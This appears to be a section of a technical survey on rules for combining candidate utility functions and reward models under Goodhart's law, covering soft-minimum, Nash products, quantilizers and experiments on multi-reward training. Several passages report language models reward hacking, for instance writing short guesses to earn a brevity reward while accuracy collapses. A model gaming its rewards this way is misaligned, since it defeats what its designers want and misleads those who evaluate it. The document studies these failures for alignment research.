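A fallback only sets a minimum for a candidate's expected utility, so the agent can risk a crash if the unlikely candidate's utility is high enough in the other outcomes. A fallback of 0.9, the value of sending both trains straight, rules this out. If the agent instead applies the logarithm to each outcome, even a fallback of zero prevents any lottery that includes a crash. A very low fallback, such as each candidate's worst outcome, gives no veto. A high fallback blocks more disasters but also lets a mistaken candidate block good options.

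Under the other rules, a candidate can block an option only if it scores that option far enough below the alternative. Suppose candidates with 99% of the credence assign a risky option a utility of 50, one with the remaining 1% assigns it −d, and all of them assign a safe option 0. The weighted average rejects the risky option only if d is above 4,950, while the soft-minimum at β = 0.1 rejects it if d is above about 46.

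Demski worried mainly about strong optimisation. A powerful search for higher scores will consider unfamiliar plans, where the candidate utility functions differ most. It may find plans that score very low under some candidates but whose high scores under the others outweigh this, and the agent can't practically ask a person about every one.

A rule that respects vetoes prevents objecting candidates from being outvoted, but it blocks a bad plan only if some candidate objects to it. Demski also noted that we should trust the scores of unfamiliar plans less, even when every candidate approves. The commenter proposed a stress test in which the agent tries to invent a new candidate that fits all the existing data but rates an unusual plan as a disaster. This would extend the veto to more plans, but a capable agent could probably invent such a candidate for almost any new plan.

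### When candidates make the same mistake

Checking the candidates against the true goal can't establish that they cover every veto. Cross and colleagues model researchers who can limit how often an agent's value function differs from the human one by more than a small tolerance. They prove that, however strict this test is, some value function passes it and still leads to the worst possible result under enough optimisation. Such a function can match the human one almost everywhere but have a thin spike at the worst state.

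The same applies to combined scores. If three candidates are each within the tolerance at a state, so are their average and their minimum. The combined score can therefore be wrong only where at least one candidate is wrong, and it will pass a test at most three times looser. The minimum removes spikes that the candidates have in different places, but a spike they share remains in the combined score. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the function in their proof isn't natural, and they don't estimate how likely training is to produce such a function.

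El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimising too hard for a measure is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Which law applies depends on how common extreme errors in the measure are.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this to errors that are correlated with the goal. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, extreme errors are rare, and the paper's formula gives the share of a high score that comes from the true goal. When the true goal has a variance of 2 and an uncorrelated error has a variance of 1, that share is two thirds. Averaging three measures with independent errors raises it to six sevenths, but if all three have the same error, it stays at two thirds.

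In one case that Majka and El-Mhamdi study, large errors in the measure are common and tend to come with low true values, so selecting for ever higher scores drives the true value towards its minimum. They call combining several measures a promising way to reduce the problem but leave it to future work.

A simple example suggests that the choice of rule matters a lot when errors are extreme. Suppose an option is really worth 50 to each of three equally likely candidates, but the agent gets one of the three numbers wrong by 1,000:

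| Rule | Score if 1,000 too high | Score if 1,000 too low |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 383 | −283 |
| Nash product, fallback of zero | 138 | Rejected |
| Soft-minimum, β = 0.1 | 54 | −939 |
| Strict minimum | 50 | −950 |

One inflated score has almost no effect on the minimum rules, but one score that is far too low makes them reject a good option. This trade-off is sensible if a missed opportunity does less harm than a disaster.

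Errors in the credences cause a similar problem. The *AISC team report* points out that an agent that averages utility functions using estimated credences maximises a proxy for the average it would calculate with ideal ones, so Goodhart's law applies again, one level up. Adding a probability distribution over the possible credences only moves the problem up another level.

### A good that no candidate values

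Suppose privacy also matters in the well-being example, but none of the candidate utility functions includes it. The agent could spend some of its 100 units on protecting privacy, but moving those units to A, B or C would be a Pareto improvement for the candidates. The weighted average, the soft-minimum and the Nash product therefore all allocate nothing to privacy. A parliament would also allocate nothing to it, unless its delegates overlook an improvement that makes none of them worse off.

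Stuart Russell warned that an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values" when its objective omits them. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* quotes this warning and explains a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that makes it precise. Suppose that increasing any feature always uses more of the agent's limited resources, and that the agent's score rises with every feature it counts. Then fully optimising the score pushes every uncounted feature to its lowest possible level, because if one were any higher, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that it counts.

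No formula can make up for a missing variable. Armstrong acknowledges this limit while defending averages over minimum rules. If an AI's target mentions only world GDP and human survival, no function of those two variables will account for human happiness. Neth notes that even a set of measures can miss features that matter, and compares features to parties bargaining over resources, with the uncounted ones left out of the negotiation. The Nash rule protects only the features included in the bargaining.

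The harm from a missing feature depends on how low that feature can go and where it starts. In one of Neth's examples, the true value is happiness plus beauty, but the agent counts only happiness. It ends up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss if it started with 3 of each but a slight gain if it started with 2 of each. If the agent could also free up money by destroying privacy that people already have, it would do so under every rule, and the rules would differ only in how they divided the money.

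Compromise can still protect a missing good by accident. Suppose each unit spent on the joint programme also produces half a unit of privacy. The averaging agent spends nothing on the programme, so it produces no privacy. The Nash agent spends 80 units and produces 40 units of privacy, while the soft-minimum agent at β = 0.1 produces about 48. This is an advantage if plans that serve every candidate also tend to provide goods that all the candidates omit. But a more powerful search might find a version of the programme that leaves out privacy and does slightly better for A, B and C, and all the rules would then choose that version.

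### Limiting the optimisation

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general reason to doubt that any combination of measures will be enough. It proves that if a very capable agent pursues a fixed objective defined over outcomes, that objective must contain a minimum amount of information about the true goal to be safe. The minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome is unattainable.

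The result applies to objectives built from several sources, such as test results, human ratings and written principles. Combining candidates can't add information about the true goal beyond what the candidates and their credences already contain.

How much the limit matters in practice depends on how rare safe outcomes are. Marklund and colleagues think a coding agent could need terabytes of information for each of millions or billions of outcomes. But suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, optimising for an unrelated goal would score only 0.001 in their formula, and a capable agent could reach any given outcome with a probability of at most one in a million. The agent would then need at least about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which designers could easily supply. The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. A second version lets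 the agent generalise within groups of outcomes but not between them, but people's values seem to have more structure than that.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with limited information can do better than uninformed behaviour if it doesn't optimise too hard. Their agent maximises its score minus a penalty for straying from a default way of acting. They show that a suitable objective and strength of optimisation exist, but not how a designer could find them.

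In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can know in advance how much optimisation is safe. We can't write down the true goal, so we can't measure how extreme the errors in its proxy are or predict when further optimisation will start doing harm. They therefore call for a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. Their claim that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default goes further than the mathematics, which covers only particular kinds of distributions.

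One way to limit optimisation is a *quantilizer*, which Cross and colleagues recommend exploring. It picks a plan at random from, say, the top-scoring 10% of ordinary plans, instead of taking the one with the highest score. Any given plan is then at most ten times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random draw from all ordinary plans. If one ordinary plan in 1,000 would destroy people's privacy, the quantilizer picks such a plan at most 1% of the time, even if none of the candidate utility functions includes privacy.

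Any of the combination rules could supply the scores a quantilizer uses to rank plans. Demski likes that a quantilizer can safely apply more optimisation as the agent becomes more certain of its goal. But a quantilizer's protection depends on ordinary plans being mostly harmless when this agent carries them out, and on the agent's own actions being the main thing that could make the world unfamiliar.

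## Experiments with combined reward models

Language models are convenient for testing these rules because developers usually train them to score well on an imperfect stand-in for what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's preferences between answers to train a *reward model*, a second network that gives any complete answer a single score. As *S2T-RLHF* (2026) explains, they then adjust the language model to raise its expected score, typically with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

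Developers who use several reward models have to combine their scores, so each reward model is loosely analogous to a candidate utility. The members of an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained to predict the same judgements, usually differ only because of randomness in training, whereas candidate utilities represent different interpretations of the goal. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) includes a theorem about averaging an ensemble that treats each member as an independent approximation of one perfect reward. Other experiments combine rewards for separate qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, all of which the designers want at once.

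### A soft-minimum over medical criteria

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (*RVPO*, 2026) trained language models on medical questions, each with its own checklist of 5 to 17 criteria. Each model generated 16 answers per question, and a judge model marked whether each answer met each criterion. They standardised the marks for each criterion by subtracting the average across the 16 answers and dividing by the standard deviation, then combined each answer's standardised marks with an equally weighted soft-minimum. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health questions.

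The table gives the best score during training, then the score at the end, averaged over five runs:

| Rule | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.207, 0.042 |
| Soft-minimum | 0.180, 0.154 | 0.214, 0.152 | 0.254, 0.217 |
| Strict minimum | 0.180, 0.136 | 0.190, 0.041 | 0.243, 0.157 |
| Average minus a variance penalty | 0.172, 0.023 | 0.215, 0.160 | 0.222, 0.153 |
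| One overall mark from the judge | 0.167, 0.072 | 0.196, 0.160 | 0.242, 0.143 |

With the average as the reward, the two larger models lost most of their best score by the end of training. This may be a Goodhart effect, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The soft-minimum did better than the average at every model size, but at 7 billion parameters the variance penalty and the single overall mark both ended with slightly higher scores than the soft-minimum.

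The soft-minimum's results also depend on choosing the sharpness well. The team raised it from 0.5 to 2 during training, a schedule they picked with a 7-billion-parameter model, using HealthBench itself. In single runs at that size, this schedule finished at 0.204, compared with 0.015 for a constant sharpness of 1 and zero for a rise from 1 to 2.

Standardising gave the criteria a common zero and unit, but it also cancelled the checklists' weights, which were 1 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. Dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant multiplier. When the team applied the weights after standardising instead, a single run with the plain average finished at 0.213, compared with 0.026 without them. That was slightly better than the soft-minimum's 0.204. One run isn't much evidence, but the result fits Armstrong's case for averaging.

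Minimum rules can also give too much weight to a faulty measure. When Montero and colleagues added heavy random noise to one criterion, the strict minimum gave it 2.1 times the weight it would have had under equal weighting, and the soft-minimum gave it 1.2 times. They detected no effect on HealthBench scores, but the errors were random, so the model had no pattern to exploit.

### Geometric means and hidden fallbacks

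The closest thing to a direct comparison of a product with a soft-minimum comes from drug design. Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, trained language models to modify molecules so that some properties improved while others stayed stable. They tried two training methods, one that combined the rewards before standardising them and another that standardised each reward first. "Success" means improving the targeted properties while keeping the others stable, and similarity measures how far the new molecule resembles the old one:

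| Training method and rule | Success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| Combine first: average | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| Combine first: geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| Standardise first: average | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| Standardise first: soft-minimum | 37.3% | 0.57 |

Both averages left the model worse than before training, while both alternatives improved it. This is good evidence against averaging when success requires meeting every condition, but a measure that defines success this way is bound to favour rules that penalise a single failure. The results don't show whether the geometric mean beats the soft-minimum, because the two used different training methods. With better-scaled rewards, the geometric mean was ahead with one language model (48.9% to 47.0%) and behind with another (40.3% to 43.4%).

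A geometric mean is a Nash product only if its scores are gains over a fallback. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that designers must specify this fallback but usually leave it implicit. For example, *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which trains a system to choose lists of items, rescales each objective so that the worst list in the current sample scores zero and the best about one, then takes a weighted geometric mean. Apart from a small floor that keeps scores above zero, this is the Nash rule with each objective's worst sampled option as its fallback. One terrible list in the sample can therefore change the ranking of the others, just as the rat study changed Abdullah's grant.

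Montero and colleagues also describe a "Nash" version of their own rule, which multiplies exp(z) across the criteria, where z is a standardised mark. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so this version ranks answers exactly as the plain average of the standardised marks does.

Another approach applies Nash bargaining to each small update to the model, with the rewards as the parties. The fallback is then to leave the model's parameters unchanged, as *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) explains. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a version for language models that weights each reward by roughly one divided by its gain from the update, which is the Nash marginal weight with equal credences. But the fallback is always the current model, so a reward that has fallen behind gets no extra weight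 for its earlier losses.

### When the easier reward wins

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained language models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and a second reward that was easier to earn. In one version, the second reward was for answers shorter than 200 tokens (word fragments). In the other, it imitated a grading fault by rewarding any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table shows the share of new problems that each model solved within four attempts:

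| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7 billion parameters | Brevity, 4 billion | Negative, 1.7 billion | Negative, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14% | 8% | 14% | 8% |
| Correctness only | 48% | 63% | 48% | 63% |
| Average | 14% | 22% | 3% | 4% |
| Weighted 90% to correctness | 20% | 21% | 4% | 62% |
| Minimum | 14% | 22% | 39% | 5% |

Models trained on the average or the brevity reward learned to write nine-token guesses. So did models trained on the minimum, although it gives no reward for a short wrong answer. A likely reason is that it also gives no reward for a correct solution longer than 200 tokens, and models trained on correctness alone averaged over 300. A short guess is sometimes correct, so it sometimes earns a reward.

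Both rewards are either 0 or 1, so multiplying them gives the same result as taking the minimum, whatever exponents we use. The experiment therefore also tests a Nash product applied to each answer with a fallback of zero, and that product does no better.

Li and colleagues prove a related result in a simple model with three actions. If a rule for combining two rewards treats them alike and gives a positive score for earning either one alone, training leads to the behaviour that favours the easier reward. An equally weighted soft-minimum meets these conditions at any finite sharpness. With β = 1, it gives 0.38 for earning one reward and missing the other, while the average gives 0.5.

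An agent with equal credence in two candidates could be right to favour the easier one. Here it was a failure, because the designers knew that correctness mattered more. A weighted average can give correctness more weight, but the training method partly erased the weights, so it was as much at fault as the average. It judges each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above the mean for a group of answers to the same problem. If none of eight answers is correct and only one is short, the short answer's reward is √7, or about 2.6, standard deviations above the mean, whether brevity is worth 0.5 or 0.1.

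To fix this, the team counted the second reward only when the answer was correct. This gave 45% and 58% in the brevity tests and 49% and 63% in the others. To decide which reward should come first, they trained briefly on each one alone and chose the one that changed the model least. That was correctness every time. Li and colleagues leave to future work the case where no reward deserves priority, and an agent with several plausible candidate utility functions may well be in that position.

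Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, saw a similar collapse within five training steps. The sum of the accuracy, format and length rewards rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. They then adjusted the weights during training, raising them for rewards that were lagging, unstable or no longer improving. With this method, one model averaged 60.7% accuracy on three maths benchmarks, compared with 37.5% under fixed weights and 55.9% before training. Its format score was lower than under fixed weights, at 70.2 compared with 94.4.

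This method resembles a soft-minimum because neglected rewards gain weight. But it uses average performance over recent training, so it can still accept an individual answer that scores terribly on one measure.

### Ensembles that share mistakes

When the rewards are several attempts to measure the same thing, the choice of rule may matter much less. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had a small language model write 32 answers to each maths question and used five judge models to pick one. The average picked a correct answer for 12 of the 120 test questions, while the minimum and an average with a penalty for disagreement each did so for 13. The best single judge did so for 9. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the test was unlikely to detect small differences between rules.

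The benefit of adding judges depends on how closely their errors are correlated. If J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, this is only 1.7. In another of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates confident answers by 10 points, the scores are the same as if those answers really were 10 points better, so detecting the error requires checking the answers against outside evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), for example, a language model trained on the average score from four different evaluators became more accurate at first, but its accuracy later declined while its score kept rising.

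By 2023, researchers had seen that ensembles of reward models help but have limits. A common test of over-optimisation uses a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the data used to train imperfect reward models, as *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) explains. Researchers then optimise for the imperfect models' scores and check whether the gold score also rises. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) warns that comparing average scores can miss errors among the highest-scoring answers, which affect training most.

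*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose an answer's true value is 5, and three reward models score it 5, 6 and 14. The average is 8.3, the minimum is 5, and the average minus 0.1 times the variance is 6.7. This last rule is roughly a soft-minimum with low sharpness. The minimum prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate the answer.

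Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that training a language model on one reward model's scores didn't improve its scores from another reward model trained on the same data. This disagreement under optimisation is the closest these ensembles come to containing rival candidate utility functions. Combining the reward models helped, especially when they had been pretrained from different random seeds, but some exploitable mistakes remained because every reward model made them.

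*Scalable Ensembling* reduces computation by giving its reward models a shared network with separate final layers. It takes the minimum of their outputs because this rule is simple and conservative. Sharing most of a network probably makes the models more likely to make the same mistakes, so this design may weaken the protection that the minimum provides.

### Rewards measured from a reference answer

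Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, used a rule that looks more like Nash bargaining. It subtracts a reference answer's reward r₀ from each reward r and adds up

log σ(r − r₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

In the usual statistical model of preferences, σ(r − r₀) is the probability that a person prefers the new answer to the reference. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities amounts to multiplying them, and if the judgements are independent, the product is the probability that the answer beats the reference on every quality. Wang and colleagues reported substantial improvements over untransformed rewards when they trained models to be both helpful and harmless.

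The reference resembles a disagreement point because the rule measures every answer from it. But matching the reference gives a factor of 0.5, whereas a zero gain makes the whole Nash product zero. An answer can therefore fall below the reference on one quality and still win:

| Difference from the reference | Product of probabilities | Nash rule with the reference as fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.25 | Allowed, with a product of 0 |
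| −1 and 10 | 0.27 | Rejected |
| −2 and 20 | 0.12 | Rejected |

The last row repeats the second answer with the rewards measured in units half the size. The answer now ranks below the reference, so the rule also lacks the Nash product's scale invariance.

The curve is shaped more like a mixture of the other two rules. Well above the reference, log σ(x) is approximately −exp(−x), the quantity that a soft-minimum with β = 1 averages. Far below the reference, log σ(x) is approximately x, as in a plain average, so the penalty for a very bad score grows much more slowly than under the soft-minimum.

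For properties that need improvement, the better-scaled geometric mean in the drug-design experiment ranks molecules the same way as this rule, with the target value as the reference.

### Nash welfare for different people

Researchers have also used Nash products to combine the preferences of different people. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) learns a separate reward for each party from recorded comparisons, then optimises one model for all of them. The paper covers the sum of the parties' rewards, their product (Nash welfare) and the welfare of the worst-off party. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes these three measures as ways to specify how a model should serve different parties.

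*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends using Nash or egalitarian welfare in reward models to improve equity between groups. *GTAlign* (2025) uses a similar rule to combine the "welfare" scores of a user and a language model. It takes the square root of their product, so the total is zero if either score is zero.

This work mainly addresses fairness. If two groups want different things, a model that partly satisfies both may be a success, because both groups' preferences count. If two candidates are rival readings of one goal, a compromise protects against choosing the wrong reading, but it serves the right one less well than optimising for that reading alone would. Testing resistance to Goodhart effects would also mean checking whether each group's learned reward still matches what the group wants after heavy optimisation, because a model can divide its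 effort fairly between two bad reward models.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare a soft-minimum, Nash bargaining and a moral parliament on utility functions that extend one goal in diverging ways. The drug-design experiment compared a soft-minimum with a geometric mean, but its rewards measured separate requirements. Smith and colleagues' soft maximin agents and Ecoffet and Lehman's voting agents were tested in tiny grid worlds and have not been compared with each other.

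Two papers provide parts of the missing test, which would compare rules for combining candidate goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a true goal and a proxy that lead to similar behaviour in most training situations but very different behaviour in some new ones. It compares maximising expected value with minimising the worst regret across situations. *Projection Optimization* (2025) provides a training framework for a family of averages that includes the ordinary mean, with the geometric mean and the strict minimum as limiting cases.

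A useful first test could avoid training the language model. Suppose that in a set of familiar questions, the accurate answers also have citations and are the ones users like best. Researchers could train three reward models, one each for accuracy, citations and user approval, and confirm that they agree on these questions. They would then write new questions on which the three criteria favor different answers, for example by having the user state a mistaken belief, so that the most pleasing answer is wrong.

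A language model would write 1,000 answers to each new question. Each rule would pick one answer from the first 10, one from the first 100 and one from all 1,000. This would increase the optimisation without the complications of training. All the rules would use the same scores and credences. The researchers would try several values of β for the soft-minimum, several fallbacks for the Nash product and at least one voting rule for the parliament, with the weighted average as a baseline.

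The researchers would mainly measure how the true quality of the chosen answers changes as the number of options grows. They would treat each reading as the true goal in turn and have people judge the answers by that standard, since the reward models may be inaccurate even for the readings they represent. They would record the credence-weighted average result, the worst result for any reading, and how much worse each rule does than averaging when the most likely reading is right. They could then repeat the test with the true reading left off the list, and again with the same error added to all three reward models.
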